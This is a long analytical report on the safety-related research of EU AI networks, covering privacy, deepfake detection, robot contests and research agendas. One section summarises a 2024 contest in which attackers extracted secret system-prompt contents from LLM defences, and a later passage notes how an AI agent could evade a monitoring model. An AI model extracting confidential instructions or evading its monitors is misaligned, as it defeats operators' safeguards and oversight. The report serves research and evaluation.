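Suppose a hospital wants to publish a study, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the results will lead an insurer to raise Anna's premium even if her record is not in the data. With ε = 0.1, adding her record can raise that chance to at most 11 per cent, ignoring δ. With ε = 1, the limit is 27 per cent. With ε = 4, the limit is 55 times the original chance, which gives her little protection against this outcome, though a risk of one in 10,000 would still stay below one in 180.

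The promise covers only the effect of including Anna's record in the study. If the study finds that smokers have more heart attacks and the insurer knows that she smokes, her premium may go up whether or not she took part.

Differentially private algorithms protect individuals by adding noise. One patient can change a count of diabetics by at most one, so a little noise is enough to hide any individual. To train a neural network, the algorithm must also limit how much each example can change the model at every step, then add noise to the sum of those changes. The limit and the noise both make the model less accurate, and much of the research is about this trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

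Differential privacy is the best example of the kind of guarantee ELSA was looking for. Its proof holds whatever the attacker knows and whatever attacks people invent later, which is true of few other defences in machine learning.

ELSA also aims to protect collaborative learning against sabotage, which is hard to combine with privacy. In federated learning, each organisation trains a shared model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. The server needs to compare these changes to catch a saboteur, but it should see only their sum to protect each organisation's privacy. ELSA notes that many methods for resisting sabotage are incompatible with those for hiding individual contributions, and lists combining the two as an open problem.

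### Synthetic data and noisy regression

A hospital that can't share its patient records may be able to share artificial ones. It trains a model on the real records and uses it to generate artificial patients with similar statistics. Researchers who treat the artificial data as real will be too confident in their results, because the data contain extra randomness from the model, plus any noise the hospital added for privacy.

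*On Consistent Bayesian Inference from Synthetic Data* (Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela, 2023), from the University of Helsinki, studies how to get correct results from Bayesian analysis of synthetic data. A Bayesian analysis produces a probability distribution, called the posterior, over the possible values of an unknown quantity. In the method, a data holder, such as a hospital, generates many synthetic data sets, each much larger than the original. The analyst calculates a posterior from each one as if it were real, then mixes all the posteriors together.

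Larger synthetic data sets bring the estimated uncertainty closer to the correct value. Suppose a hospital has measured the blood pressure of 100 patients, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 10. With the real data, an analyst could estimate the average with an uncertainty of 10/√100 = 1. With many synthetic data sets of 100 patients each, mixing the posteriors gives an uncertainty of √(1 + 1 + 1), or about 1.73. The first term comes from the uncertainty in the real data, the second from drawing the artificial patients at random, and the third from the analyst having only 100 of them in each set. With 2,000 artificial patients per set, the last two terms shrink to 0.05 each, and the uncertainty is √(1 + 0.05 + 0.05), or about 1.05.

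Räisä and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, the mixture approaches the correct posterior as the synthetic data sets grow. Making the data sets larger doesn't have to weaken privacy, because the hospital can generate as many artificial patients as it likes from one noisy summary of the real ones. The theorem also requires the hospital and the analyst to make compatible assumptions, which is hard to ensure in practice because a hospital can't foresee every question researchers will ask. If the hospital's model assumes that blood pressure doesn't depend on age, its artificial patients will show no such link, and an analyst looking for one will be misled however many data sets there are.

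*Noise-Aware Differentially Private Regression via Meta-Learning* (Räisä, Markou et al., 2024), a second Helsinki paper, written with researchers at Cambridge and Microsoft, dealt with small data sets, where noise reduces accuracy most. The researchers trained a neural network on thousands of simulated data sets with privacy noise already added. The network learned to make predictions from noisy data and to estimate how uncertain they were. Given real data with the same kind of noise, it needed only one pass to make its predictions. The researchers also improved the underlying theory, so that the same privacy guarantee needed at least 25 per cent less noise in the settings they compared.

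They tested the network, which had been trained only on simulated data, on records of the age, height and weight of 544 !Kung people from the Dobe area of southern Africa. They compared it with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for small data sets, which they had tuned carefully and trained with differential privacy. The two did about equally well with many records, but the network did much better with few. It was also several orders of magnitude faster to use. The Gaussian process sometimes did slightly better in simulations that suited it perfectly.

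One example in this test used 300 people, with privacy settings of ε = 1 and δ = 0.001. In its own 2023 paper, the Helsinki group advises making δ much smaller than one divided by the number of people, because otherwise the definition of differential privacy allows algorithms that clearly violate privacy. For 300 people, that limit is 0.0033, only about three times the δ used. A hospital would want a stricter setting, which would add more noise and make the predictions less accurate.

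Angelov lists both papers among ELSA's results. The regression paper acknowledges ELSA's grant alongside several from Finnish research funders, and some of its authors had British or company funding. As with TAILOR and the research on shields, the EU was one of several funders that could have made the work possible.

### Law, governance and explanation

Lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists worked on the third grand challenge. According to CORDIS, the group spent its first 18 months holding workshops and interviews about how people certify AI systems, including what certifiers do in practice and what technical assumptions they make. It used the results to analyze systems of AI governance. It also studied how to build technical methods into legal and ethical rules.

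The group developed models that explain their decisions through prototypes, which are typical examples. Such a model might label a picture a swan because it resembles three particular swans in the training data, and show those three to the user. This has an advantage over a heat map, which is added after the decision and may not reflect how the model reached it. But prototypes may also mislead, because two pictures can resemble each other in ways the user doesn't notice.

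ELSA argued that nobody can call a system "safe and secure AI" until the people who use it understand the underlying model well enough to supervise it. Read literally, this standard would exclude every large language model in use today. ELSA also gave the example of European data protection law, which forbids a language model to spread private data. If nobody can prove that the model will never do so, its provider may be unable to show that it complies.

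The EU's AI Act relies heavily on technical standards and certification. ELSA members helped write an international standard on explainable AI, but the network described the effectiveness of standards and certification as unknown, and repeated the criticism that private bodies write the standards without much democratic control. It also doubted that there could be a universal measure of whether a model is interpretable, since this depends on who is trying to understand it.

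The robotics use case came closest to turning a principle into a requirement. A robot in someone's kitchen should keep a minimum distance from people, move slowly near them, and announce what it is about to do, such as fetching an object from the shelf and putting it on the table. An inspector can measure distance and speed, but it is harder to test whether the announcements give people real control, because people may stop listening after hearing many of them.

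The third challenge's interviews and interpretable models went beyond principles. But ELSA's reports to the Commission up to February 2024 did not include an oversight procedure that a hospital or public authority had tried out, with figures for how many errors people caught. Such evidence would have been comparable to a certified radius for robustness.

### The ELSA Benchmarks platform

ELSA built a website where researchers can download data for the use cases, submit their methods and compare results. The site has run since June 2023 and had data and metrics for all six use cases by early 2024, according to CORDIS.

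The best-documented competition was about invoices. Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues (2024), in *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, describe a task in which ten simulated companies must train a shared model to answer questions such as how much a customer owes, without revealing who their suppliers are. The data included 336,842 questions and answers about 37,669 real documents from 6,574 suppliers.

In the first track, competitors had to reduce the amount of data exchanged between the companies and the server while keeping at least 95 per cent of the score of the organisers' own solution. In that solution, two of the ten companies took part in each of ten rounds, and each sent and received 1.12 gigabytes per round, for a total of about 45 gigabytes. The score gave partial credit for near misses, which makes sense when a scanner misreads a letter in a name but less sense for amounts of money. An answer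 of 1260.00 instead of 1250.00 gets most of the marks because six of its seven characters are right. The organisers also reported strict accuracy, which was 77 per cent for their own solution.

The second track required differential privacy with ε of 1, 4 or 8. The organisers defined one "record" as all the data from one supplier. This is harder to protect than a single invoice, because the average supplier had about six documents and 51 questions in the data, and the algorithm has to hide their combined influence. Each team also had to submit a mathematical proof of privacy, which the organisers checked by hand. At ε = 8 the factor e^ε is almost 3,000, so a valid proof at that level guarantees little by itself. Attacks on the finished model would give a better idea of the actual risk, and the organisers had set aside a separate part of the data for a later competition in such attacks.

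By the end of May 2024, 382 people or teams from 21 countries had registered, but the first track received only 13 submissions and the second only six. Tobaben and colleagues discuss ways to make it easier to take part. The winners who helped to write the paper worked in the United States, Japan and India. ELSA's competition had therefore attracted researchers from outside Europe, though the number who completed the task was small for an event at one of the largest AI conferences.

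Other use cases ran competitions too. The cybersecurity team's 2025 contest was for programs that detect malicious Android apps. ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* lists three tests. In the first, an attacker changes the numbers that describe an app to the detector. In the second, the attacker has to change the app itself, which is more realistic because the altered app must still run. The third uses newer apps than those in the training data, since detectors become less accurate as software changes. ELSA wanted to know whether a detector that resists deliberate attacks also stays accurate for longer, or whether the two problems need different solutions.

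For the multimedia use case, *Distinguishing Multimodal DeepFakes from Natural Images* (Baraldi, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2023) presented a challenge on telling AI-generated images from real ones. The driving team planned to score camera systems on how well they handle bad weather, sun glare, unfamiliar cities and unknown objects, and on how well they estimate their own uncertainty.

A certified radius doesn't cover sun glare or ageing software, so the benchmarks complement the proofs. Companies can also use the benchmarks without understanding the mathematics. But the benchmarks need maintenance, because a malware test from 2025 is of little use in 2030 unless someone keeps adding new apps.

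### The 2024 language-model contest

ELSA's researchers also helped to run a contest at the 2024 Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) on the security of large language models. A company that uses a language model as a chatbot gives it instructions that customers don't see, and these sometimes contain confidential information. The organisers wanted to know whether anyone could stop a model from revealing a secret in those instructions.

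The competition used a cybersecurity format called capture the flag. In the first phase, teams built defences to stop two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2, from revealing a secret. A defence could include extra instructions to the model, a conventional program that checked the model's answers, and a second use of a language model as a filter. The chatbot also had to remain useful, so a defence could not simply make it refuse every request. In the second phase, teams tried to extract the secrets from one another's defences. They could practise as much as they liked before making a limited number of scored attempts.

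*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that 163 teams registered. Of these, 39 submitted 72 defences, 44 of which passed the usefulness test. Attackers held 137,063 conversations with these 44, an average of more than 3,000 each. Thirty-five teams broke at least one defence, and every defence failed at least once.

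Even one failure in thousands of attempts is a poor record for protecting a secret, because the first person to extract it can publish it. A chatbot with a million users would also face far more attempts than any defence in the contest. However, the defenders were volunteers with USD 20 of model credit per team, and both models are now several generations old. The contest is better evidence about this way of defending a model than about how well today's systems keep secrets.

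ELSA had already offered an explanation in 2023. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text through the same channel and cannot reliably tell which it should follow. Conventional software keeps commands and data separate to avoid this problem. None of the defences in the contest could restore that separation because they all had to work around an existing model.

The organisers published the conversations and the software for running the contest so that others could test new defences. The three lead authors came from ETH Zurich, an ELSA partner that received no EU money, and CISPA and Microsoft also took part. Angelov counts the paper among ELSA's results, but the contest might well have happened without the grant, given who organised it.

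### Foundation models and the limits of guarantees

From ELSA's more than 200 publications, Angelov's presentation singles out three papers from 2025 and 2026. Two are the papers on certified explanations and uncertainty attacks. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) wrote the third, *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML and Foundation Models*. ELSA's research also includes Jan Wehner's prize-winning doctoral work at CISPA on defending language models, and Angelov mentions a joint study with the organisation SaferAI on how AI changes cybersecurity risks.

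The paper by Binkyte and colleagues addresses conflicts between the goals of trustworthy AI, a problem that runs through all of ELSA's research. Noise added to protect privacy tends to hurt small groups most, because a model has few examples of them, so more privacy can mean less fairness. An explanation of a decision can leak information about the training data. Causal reasoning means working out what would change if someone altered one factor and left the rest alone. It could help with such conflicts by showing, for instance, whether a model uses someone's postcode because it affects the outcome or because it stands in for ethnicity.

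Balancing these properties is still a different task from alignment. In its 2023 chapter on language models, ELSA acknowledged that the debate about alignment deserved attention, but chose to concentrate on "the imminent risks of the current technology". Those risks were serious, and the contest confirmed one of them. But the choice left ELSA's strongest methods untested on what a general-purpose model might do on its own.

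It is doubtful that certificates of robustness would help with that question, because they depend on a measure of how much an attacker has changed the input. Such measures work tolerably for pictures but less well for text, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and mean the same. ELSA recognised a similar problem with pictures, where moving an object or changing the light alters thousands of pixels, and it wanted certificates based on more meaningful measures of similarity.

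A certificate also proves only that a model's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, it will give the same advice for any variation of the question within the certified radius. The attacker in these proofs is an outsider who tampers with the input, whereas research on control has to consider a model that causes harm itself, on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

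ELSA wrote that formal guarantees are no "silver bullet", because each one depends on assumptions about the attacker that may be unrealistic. It also admitted that methods for certifying robustness often don't scale to complex networks. Where no proof was available, it recommended extensive testing, backup systems, monitoring, and fast recovery after an attack. Researchers who study control use several of the same methods, so ELSA's members had relevant skills, though they mostly had other threats in mind.

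Some of the guarantees carry over to larger models. Training a language model from scratch with differential privacy had proved impossible at acceptable accuracy when ELSA wrote about it in 2023, but adapting an existing model to a smaller set of sensitive data was already feasible. A hospital could therefore train a general model further on its own records and prove a limit on what the model reveals about any patient in them. The proof would not cover the original developer's training data.

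Robustness research could also make monitors more reliable. Many plans for controlling AI agents use a second, smaller model to check what the first one is doing. An agent trying to get past the monitor is in effect making adversarial examples, so a monitor that resists small manipulations would be harder to fool. But the agent could choose a completely different way of doing harm, which robustness within a given distance of known examples would not cover.

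Differential privacy succeeded because researchers found an exact definition of what it means for a record to make little difference to a result. Honesty has no equally exact definition, so developers can neither prove that a system is honest nor enforce honesty with a shield, and they have to rely on tests like the SaTML contest. Such tests can show that a defence fails, but they cannot cover every situation, as ELSA warned about self-driving cars.

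## Safety-related research in the other seven networks

TAILOR and ELSA named safety among their aims. The other seven networks worked mainly on other subjects, so their safety research is mixed in with a much larger body of work. A result counts as safety-related here if it concerns robustness, privacy, human oversight, the detection of misuse or the evaluation of models. This broad definition includes, for example, a tool for spotting faked videos, which protects the public from people who misuse AI but does not make any AI system safer.

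### ELISE's certificate for machine learning

ELISE linked machine-learning researchers across the ELLIS research programmes. It treated ethical, trustworthy and robust AI both as subjects for individual programmes and as themes for all of them. Its clearest result under the test is a certificate for AI systems. According to CORDIS, this was the first commercial certificate of its kind, and ELISE partners created it and put it on the market together with a white paper on certifying machine-learning applications.

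The certificate covers supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. This is the easiest kind of machine learning to inspect. An inspector can hold back some of the labelled examples, count how many the system gets right and compare the result with the accuracy its users need. A chatbot has no list of right answers, because many replies to the same question may be acceptable. Even for supervised learning, the result holds only for data like the test data. A system tested on X-rays from one hospital's scanner may do worse on X-rays from another's.

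CORDIS does not list how many systems have earned or failed to earn the certificate, so it is hard to tell whether the certificate has made any product safer. ELSA described the effectiveness of certification in general as unknown. Unlike most of the networks' results, the certificate has the advantage that a certifier can keep selling it without a grant.

### HumanE-AI-Net and human oversight

HumanE-AI-Net brought AI researchers together with specialists in human-computer interaction and the cognitive and social sciences. According to AI4Europe's *Europe's Network of AI Excellence Centres*, they wanted to develop robust systems that can "understand" people and behave appropriately in complex social settings.

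Human oversight is the part of the test most relevant to research on systems that understand people. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it. A diagnostic system that noticed this could ask the doctor for an opinion before showing its own. But a system could also use what it knows about a person's attention and habits to persuade them to accept a bad suggestion. This research therefore passes the test only where it helps people notice and correct the machine's mistakes.

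The network did much of its research in short microprojects, so its contribution to oversight probably consists of many small studies. The European Commission credits the first four networks jointly with a better understanding of large language models and of people and AI working as one system, but it does not specify what each network contributed.

### How AI4Media's deepfake detector works

AI4Media developed AI for the media industry, and its most substantial safety-related work was on deepfakes, which are images or videos faked with deep learning. The Centre for Research and Technology Hellas (CERTH), which led the network, built an online detection service called MeVer. *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service* (Baxevanakis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2022) explains how the service works. Researchers from IBM and the news organisations Deutsche Welle and Agence France-Presse co-wrote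 the paper.

The service looks for face swaps, in which one person's face replaces another's. A journalist enters the web address of a video, and the service takes these steps:

1. It downloads the video and splits it into shots. To find the cuts, it compares frames one second apart and looks for sudden changes.
2. It searches up to 64 frames of each shot for faces. It cuts out each face with some of the background, because a false face may leave flaws around its edge.
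3. It groups the faces that look alike, so that each group should be one person. It drops any group that appears in less than a fifth of the shot's frames, since the face detector sometimes mistakes other objects for faces.
4. Five neural networks each estimate the probability that a face is fake, and the service averages their answers.
5. It averages the results for each person in a shot. The person with the highest average sets the score for the shot, and the shot with the highest score sets the score for the whole video.

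Suppose a news clip has three shots. A presenter scores 0.10 in the first. In the second, an interviewer scores 0.20 and a minister 0.80. The presenter scores 0.15 in the third. The clip then scores 0.80, which is above the 0.50 threshold for "fake". The journalist can also see the score for each shot and each face, so they can check the minister's face without watching the whole clip again.

Taking the highest score makes sense because one fake face is enough to make a video misleading, but every extra face adds another chance of a false alarm. If the service wrongly suspected one genuine face in ten, and its mistakes were independent, it would raise a false alarm for 65 per cent of genuine videos showing ten people. CERTH-ITI's *Model Card* (2022), a document that tells users what the service can and can't do, warns that blurred faces can cause false alarms and that small faces in the background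 count as much as the main ones.

### How accurate it was

Baxevanakis and colleagues compared MeVer with a publicly available detector from DeepWare on three collections of videos. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes that a detector catches and the share of genuine videos that it clears. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Collection | Did MeVer train on it? | MeVer (%) | DeepWare (%) | MeVer under an invisible attack (%) | MeVer under the strongest attack (%) |
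|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | No | 70.3 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 50.5 |
| Celeb-DF | No | 82.8 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| WildDeepfake | One network of five | 84.9 | 67.0 | 63.0 | 50.0 |

The Celeb-DF result is the best guide to how MeVer would do on unfamiliar face swaps. WildDeepfake is more realistic because it contains deepfakes from video-sharing sites, but one of the five networks had trained on it. FaceForensics++ includes two techniques that change a person's expression without replacing the face. MeVer scored only 58 and 59 per cent on these, compared with 78 and 86 per cent on the two kinds of face swap. Its training data contained few or no altered expressions.

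The usefulness of an 83 per cent score depends on how many of the videos a newsroom checks are fake. Suppose MeVer is right about 83 per cent of fakes and 83 per cent of genuine videos. If a newsroom checks 1,000 videos and only 10 are fake, the service will flag about 8 fakes and 168 genuine videos, so only about 5 per cent of its warnings will be correct. If half of the videos are fake, 83 per cent of its warnings will be correct. The service is therefore much more useful for checking clips that already look suspicious than for screening every incoming video. In the European Commission's *An arms race over disinformation*, Akis Papadopoulos of CERTH calls AI4Media's tools a "first line of defence" and not a replacement for human judgement.

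The last two columns of the table show the results of the researchers' attacks on their own service. They altered fake videos to make the five networks classify them as genuine, and limited the size of the changes to 0.2, measured in three different ways. In the strongest attack, every value in the picture could change by up to 0.2. MeVer could then no longer tell real from fake, although a person could see traces of the attack. A milder attack limited the overall distance between the original and altered pictures, the same measure ELSA's researchers used in their work on certified explanations. It left no visible traces but reduced accuracy on WildDeepfake from 85 to 63 per cent. A third attack, which limited the sum of all the changes, had no noticeable effect.

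All three attacks require access to the networks' internals. CERTH therefore kept the code and the trained networks private and let only trusted partners use the service. Approved journalists could reach it through a browser plug-in, InVID-WeVerify, and through Truly Media, a platform for checking content. The secrecy was sensible, but it stopped outside researchers from looking for weaknesses CERTH had missed.

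The European Commission's list of the networks' success stories includes a deepfake detection service used during the war in Ukraine and the Israel-Palestine conflict. The Commission does not name the service or say how many videos journalists checked. A US State Department award also helped pay for MeVer, so AI4Media deserves only part of the credit for it.

### How the detectors cope with newer generators

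The 2022 version of MeVer could not detect entirely artificial faces or fake voices. It was also of little use against generators that create whole scenes from text, because it was designed to detect manipulated faces. According to its model card, a detector's performance depends heavily on which manipulations were in its training data and is not guaranteed for new ones.

AI4Media's later research shows how serious this problem is. CERTH trained four kinds of neural network on FaceForensics++ (Sebe, Formentini et al., 2024, *Final Version of Human- and Society-centered AI algorithms*). Their balanced accuracy was 95 to 98 per cent on other videos from the same collection, but fell to between 57 and 64 per cent on two unfamiliar collections.

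Some of the techniques in those collections were new to the networks, but that can't explain the whole drop. CERTH also trained networks to identify the technique behind each fake. Those trained to recognise FaceSwap in FaceForensics++ recognised none of the FaceSwap videos in another collection, FakeAVCeleb. When CERTH trained on FakeAVCeleb and tested on FaceForensics++, the networks recognised less than 1 per cent of the FaceSwap videos. They had probably learned how the videos in one collection look, including their compression and picture quality, as much as the traces of the technique.

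Neural networks trained on a newer, higher-quality dataset recognised 63 to 69 per cent of the fakes made with one technique in a dataset they had not been trained on, compared with 11 to 38 per cent for those trained on FakeAVCeleb.

Another approach is to create harder training data. Researchers in Bucharest trained one network to alter real pictures until they fooled a deepfake detector, while another checked that the results still looked realistic. They then trained the detector on these pictures and repeated the process. They measured the chance that the detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine video, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After 30 rounds, this rose from 0.69 to 0.78 on Celeb-DF, and with three networks producing the fakes it reached 0.81. MeVer had scored 0.93 on the same measure in 2022. Four of its five networks had been trained on a much larger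 collection with more than 100,000 fakes, so varied training data may help more than generating harder examples from a small collection.

CERTH developed RINE, a detector for images generated entirely by AI. It uses CLIP, a large model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP's early layers respond to fine details such as texture, and its later layers respond to what the picture shows. An earlier detector used only the last layer. RINE also uses the layers before it, where traces of the image generator are more likely to survive, and learns how much weight to give each layer.

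CERTH trained RINE on pictures of cars, cats, chairs and horses from a single older generator, ProGAN, and tested it on 20 collections of real and artificial images. Its average accuracy was 91.5 per cent, compared with 80.9 per cent for the best earlier method. Without the extra layers, its accuracy fell to 82.5 per cent. It did well on some generators of a completely different type, scoring 95 per cent on an early version of DALL-E, but it scored only 76 per cent on another early generator of that type.

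These results show that a detector can work on images from generators that were not used to train it. But none of the 20 collections contained pictures from anything newer than the early diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. Today's generators make far more convincing pictures, so the 91.5 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well RINE would work on them. RINE's more lasting advantage may be its training time of only about eight minutes, since researchers could quickly update it for each new generator.

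Tools that detect generated text also have to keep up with new generators. In February 2024, Deutsche Welle and the Athens Technology Centre were testing eight AI4Media services in a laboratory version of Truly Media, according to AI4Media's *Eight new AI services to support future media verification work* (2024). One checked whether a tweet had been written by GPT-2, a model from 2019, although ChatGPT had been available for more than a year. Two others looked for artificial speech, one from a particular program and the other from a wider range of voice generators.

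Papadopoulos told the Commission that the team had to update its models continuously, and Yiannis Kompatsiaris, who led AI4Media, compared the work to an arms race. ELSA preferred proofs for this reason. But proving that a detector catches every fake would require a precise description of everything a future generator might produce, which nobody has. Detection will therefore need regular funding for as long as generators improve, which a four-year grant can't provide.

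Other projects have taken up some of this work. AI4Europe lists what appears to be RINE among the results of vera.ai, another EU project on disinformation. Vera.ai's tools also include a detector for swapped faces and altered expressions in video, according to EBU's *And that's a wrap! Conclusion of the veraAI project* (2025). Altered expressions were MeVer's main weakness, though the newer detector may not be derived from MeVer.

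### euROBIN's coopetitions

euROBIN's subject is how robots can share skills, software and data, so that a method developed for one machine also works on another. It tests this in "coopetitions", where teams compete against each other but also earn points when others use their work. Most robot contests reward only a team's own performance, so teams often solve the same problems separately.

*Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (Serra, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) describes the first coopetition, held in Nancy in November 2024. Fifteen teams took part in three leagues. Industrial robots performed tasks on an electronic board, such as inserting a probe and winding a cable. Service robots fetched objects in kitchens, and outdoor robots delivered parcels. From July until the day before the event, teams could offer one another "modules" through an online marketplace. A module could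 be software, hardware or data, such as a program that recognises objects or a digital model of a kitchen. The marketplace ended up with 90 modules.

The organisers divided each task into milestones, such as opening a dishwasher. A team that failed a milestone got nothing. Otherwise its score was

l × (b × (1 + q/50) − p)

Here b is the basic number of points and p is the penalty for bad behaviour such as collisions. A non-expert referee gave a mark q from 0 to 10 for how well the robot did the job, which could raise the score by up to 20 per cent. The factor l was at most 1, and lower if the team made the milestone easier, for example by steering the robot remotely. If the robot used another team's module, the organisers multiplied the result by ten, and the module's developer received a quarter of it as a royalty.

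Suppose a milestone is worth 100 points, the referee gives 5 out of 10, the robot works without help and a collision costs 20 points:

| Robot's run | Score | Team keeps | Module's developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own modules, no collision | 110 | 110 | – |
| Own modules, one collision | 90 | 90 | – |
| Borrowed module, no collision | 1,100 | 825 | 275 |
| Borrowed module, one collision | 900 | 675 | 225 |

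A robot that hits something while using a borrowed module scores six times as many points as a careful robot that uses only its team's own work. In this example, the collision penalty would have to reach about 95 of the 110 points to cancel the advantage of borrowing. The scoring encouraged sharing, as the organisers intended, but it made safety a minor consideration.

Teams mostly borrowed what was easy to install. Maps, furniture models, and programs for vision and speech were popular, but few teams borrowed the software that controls a robot's movements, because it depends on the particular robot. Using several borrowed modules earned no more than using one. The organisers relied largely on teams to declare truthfully what they had used, and most teams wanted a system that required proof. Of the 16 people who answered a questionnaire afterwards, five had only developed their own modules,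 six had only used other people's, and five had done both.

The coopetition counts as an evaluation of robustness because it tested robots outside their own laboratories. Service robots had trouble with drawers, cabinets and dishwashers even in the kitchen their team had chosen, and did worse when the referees picked a kitchen at random. They rarely handled objects without help, and several teams resorted to remote control. The drone team completed most of its deliveries, though it flew inside a safety net. Serra and colleagues do not report the number of collisions, which would have been the most useful figure for safety.

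Sharing modules can improve safety or reduce it. If ten teams use the same program for recognising people, each may find faults that the others missed, but any fault they all miss will be in all ten teams' robots.

euROBIN has since shown more independent machines. On 2 September 2026 it brought 15 robots to the European Parliament, where four of them cleared a breakfast table together without human control, according to DLR's *AI-powered robotics in Europe* (2026). The objects lay at random on the table, so the robots could not simply repeat fixed movements. This was impressive after the difficulties in Nancy, but one successful demonstration does not show how often the robots drop a plate or bump into someone.

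### ELIAS, ENFIELD and dAIEDGE

The subjects of the three newest networks raise their own safety problems. ELIAS's work on sustainable AI includes modelling the effects of government policies. A government that relies on such a model needs to know when its forecasts are likely to be wrong, and research on that question would count as model evaluation. According to CORDIS, ELIAS chose to measure its success by collaborations, publications, patents and technologies in use. It could do well on all of these without studying the model's errors.

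ENFIELD covers green, adaptive, human-centric and trustworthy AI. The last two themes include oversight and robustness by definition. Adaptive AI is harder to test because a system that keeps learning after its release can come to behave differently from the version that inspectors approved.

dAIEDGE works on running AI on local devices. This can protect privacy, because a camera that analyses pictures itself does not have to send them to a company's data centre. But it also makes some attacks easier. CERTH could hide MeVer's networks on its own server, whereas anyone who buys a camera can take it apart and try to copy the model inside. An attacker with a copy can use the kind of attack that defeated MeVer. Developers also have to shrink a model to fit a small device, and the smaller version may fail on unusual inputs that the original handled correctly.

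### How much of each programme passes the test

An EU project divides its activities into work packages, which consist of tasks. These give a rough idea of how much of a programme concerned safety, but do not show how much money or time each part received.

| Network | Parts compared | Parts that pass | Subjects that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELISE | 7 work packages | Some of 1 | Certification |
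| AI4Media | 6 tasks in one work package | Most of 1, some of 2 others | Deepfake detection, content moderation, privacy |
| euROBIN | 4 scientific areas and 3 fields of application | Some of 2 | Safe physical contact, trustworthy design |

The numbering of ELISE's deliverables, the reports and other products it owed the Commission, suggests that it had seven work packages, covering the research agenda, senior researchers, doctoral training, computing, industry, outreach and management. CORDIS lists 31 public deliverables. Only one, a report on certification by Johannes Kepler University Linz, is clearly safety-related, and another covers ethical and legal advice. This count understates ELISE's safety research, because its scientists published their results in papers and used the deliverables mainly to report on how the network was run.

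For AI4Media, the comparison covers only the work package on people and society, where one would expect research on misuse. The task on manipulated media passes most clearly, although three of its nine studies in the final year were about producing artificial content, such as pictures of people trying on clothes. The task on content moderation partly passes, since moderators have to detect misuse, but it mainly produced policy advice. A third task had "privacy-enhanced" recommendations in its title, but its only study that year used language models to label news articles. The other three tasks dealt with political debate, local news and how people perceive social media.

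According to CORDIS, one of euROBIN's four scientific areas aims to make robots safer and more reliable when they touch people or objects, and another aims to make them usable and trustworthy. The other two are about learning and sharing knowledge. The call for a robotics network had not mentioned safety, so the researchers added it. But the first area also covers energy efficiency, and the network's three fields of application (manufacturing, personal robots and outdoor robots) are about what robots can do.

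The other four networks can be compared only more loosely, using their stated aims. ENFIELD fits the test best, since two of its four themes meet it. HumanE-AI-Net comes close where it studied how people supervise machines, and dAIEDGE comes close where it protects data or models on a device. ELIAS fits least, since only its interest in how AI affects individuals and society leads directly to questions about harm.

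## Research agendas and advice to EU institutions

The networks could also influence safety research they did not do themselves by persuading the Commission to fund it. Their main tool was the strategic research agenda, in which a group of researchers sets out the problems it thinks should be funded over the next several years. ICT-48 required each network to write one, and the Commission's 2026 call for networks on AI in science has the same requirement, according to CORDIS. ELSA also advised officials directly on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

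### From an agenda to a call for proposals

Before anyone can get a grant for an idea in a network's agenda, the idea normally has to appear in both the roadmap of the AI, Data and Robotics Association (ADRA) and the Commission's work programme, which contains the calls for proposals. ADRA represents companies and researchers in their partnership with the Commission. Its founders include CLAIRE, ELLIS and associations for robotics, data and AI. Commission officials consult ADRA's roadmap when they draft a work programme, but they don't have to follow it.

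The four ICT-48 networks worked with ELSA and euROBIN on a joint strategic research agenda. TAILOR and ELISE led the writing with support from VISION, according to CORDIS. The six networks launched the agenda with the Commission in Brussels on 4 July 2023, and AI on Demand's *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (2023) announced the first public version that September. The agenda was an input to ADRA's next roadmap, according to ELISE's final report on CORDIS. That roadmap came out in February 2024 as Heintz, Belbachir and Curry (2024), *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027*.

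Many of the same people worked on the networks and on ADRA's roadmap. Fredrik Heintz, who coordinated TAILOR, is the roadmap's first editor. In the revised edition, Heintz, Belbachir and Curry (2026) list the leaders of the other three ICT-48 networks, Samuel Kaski, Yiannis Kompatsiaris and Paul Lukowicz, among the contributors. The networks' ideas could therefore have reached ADRA without a joint agenda. CLAIRE and ELLIS had also helped write the previous roadmap, published in September 2020, the month the first networks started work.

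There is less evidence that the networks' agendas influenced the calls. The European Commission writes only that the joint agenda "can serve" as a basis for Horizon Europe. The clearest link between a roadmap and a call is the 2022 network topic, which let applicants choose any priority in the partnership's roadmap that earlier networks had not covered. But the roadmap in force at the time, from 2020, predated all the networks' agendas.

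A later project, ELLIOT, looks like a better candidate. According to CISPA, it will train a family of open foundation models that handle several kinds of data, and study the legal and social problems they raise. This fits the priority on foundation models that the networks added to their joint agenda in 2024, and Angelov lists ELLIOT among the projects that followed from ELSA. But by then research funders everywhere were interested in foundation models, so the Commission hardly needed the networks to suggest them.

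The route is also slow. A priority that the networks agreed on in mid-2023 could enter ADRA's roadmap in early 2024 and a call in 2025, so the researchers who won the grant might start work in 2026. Heintz and colleagues list the mismatch between funding cycles and the speed of technology among the reasons European research rarely leads to dominant companies.

Safety shares space in the research agendas with many other subjects. ADRA's 2026 edition groups its research recommendations into six "big tickets". One covers effective and trustworthy general-purpose systems, and another covers tools for complying with regulation. The other four cover technical foundations, data, robots and AI for science. Of the 64 pages on the big tickets, 17 are about robots and nine are about general-purpose systems.

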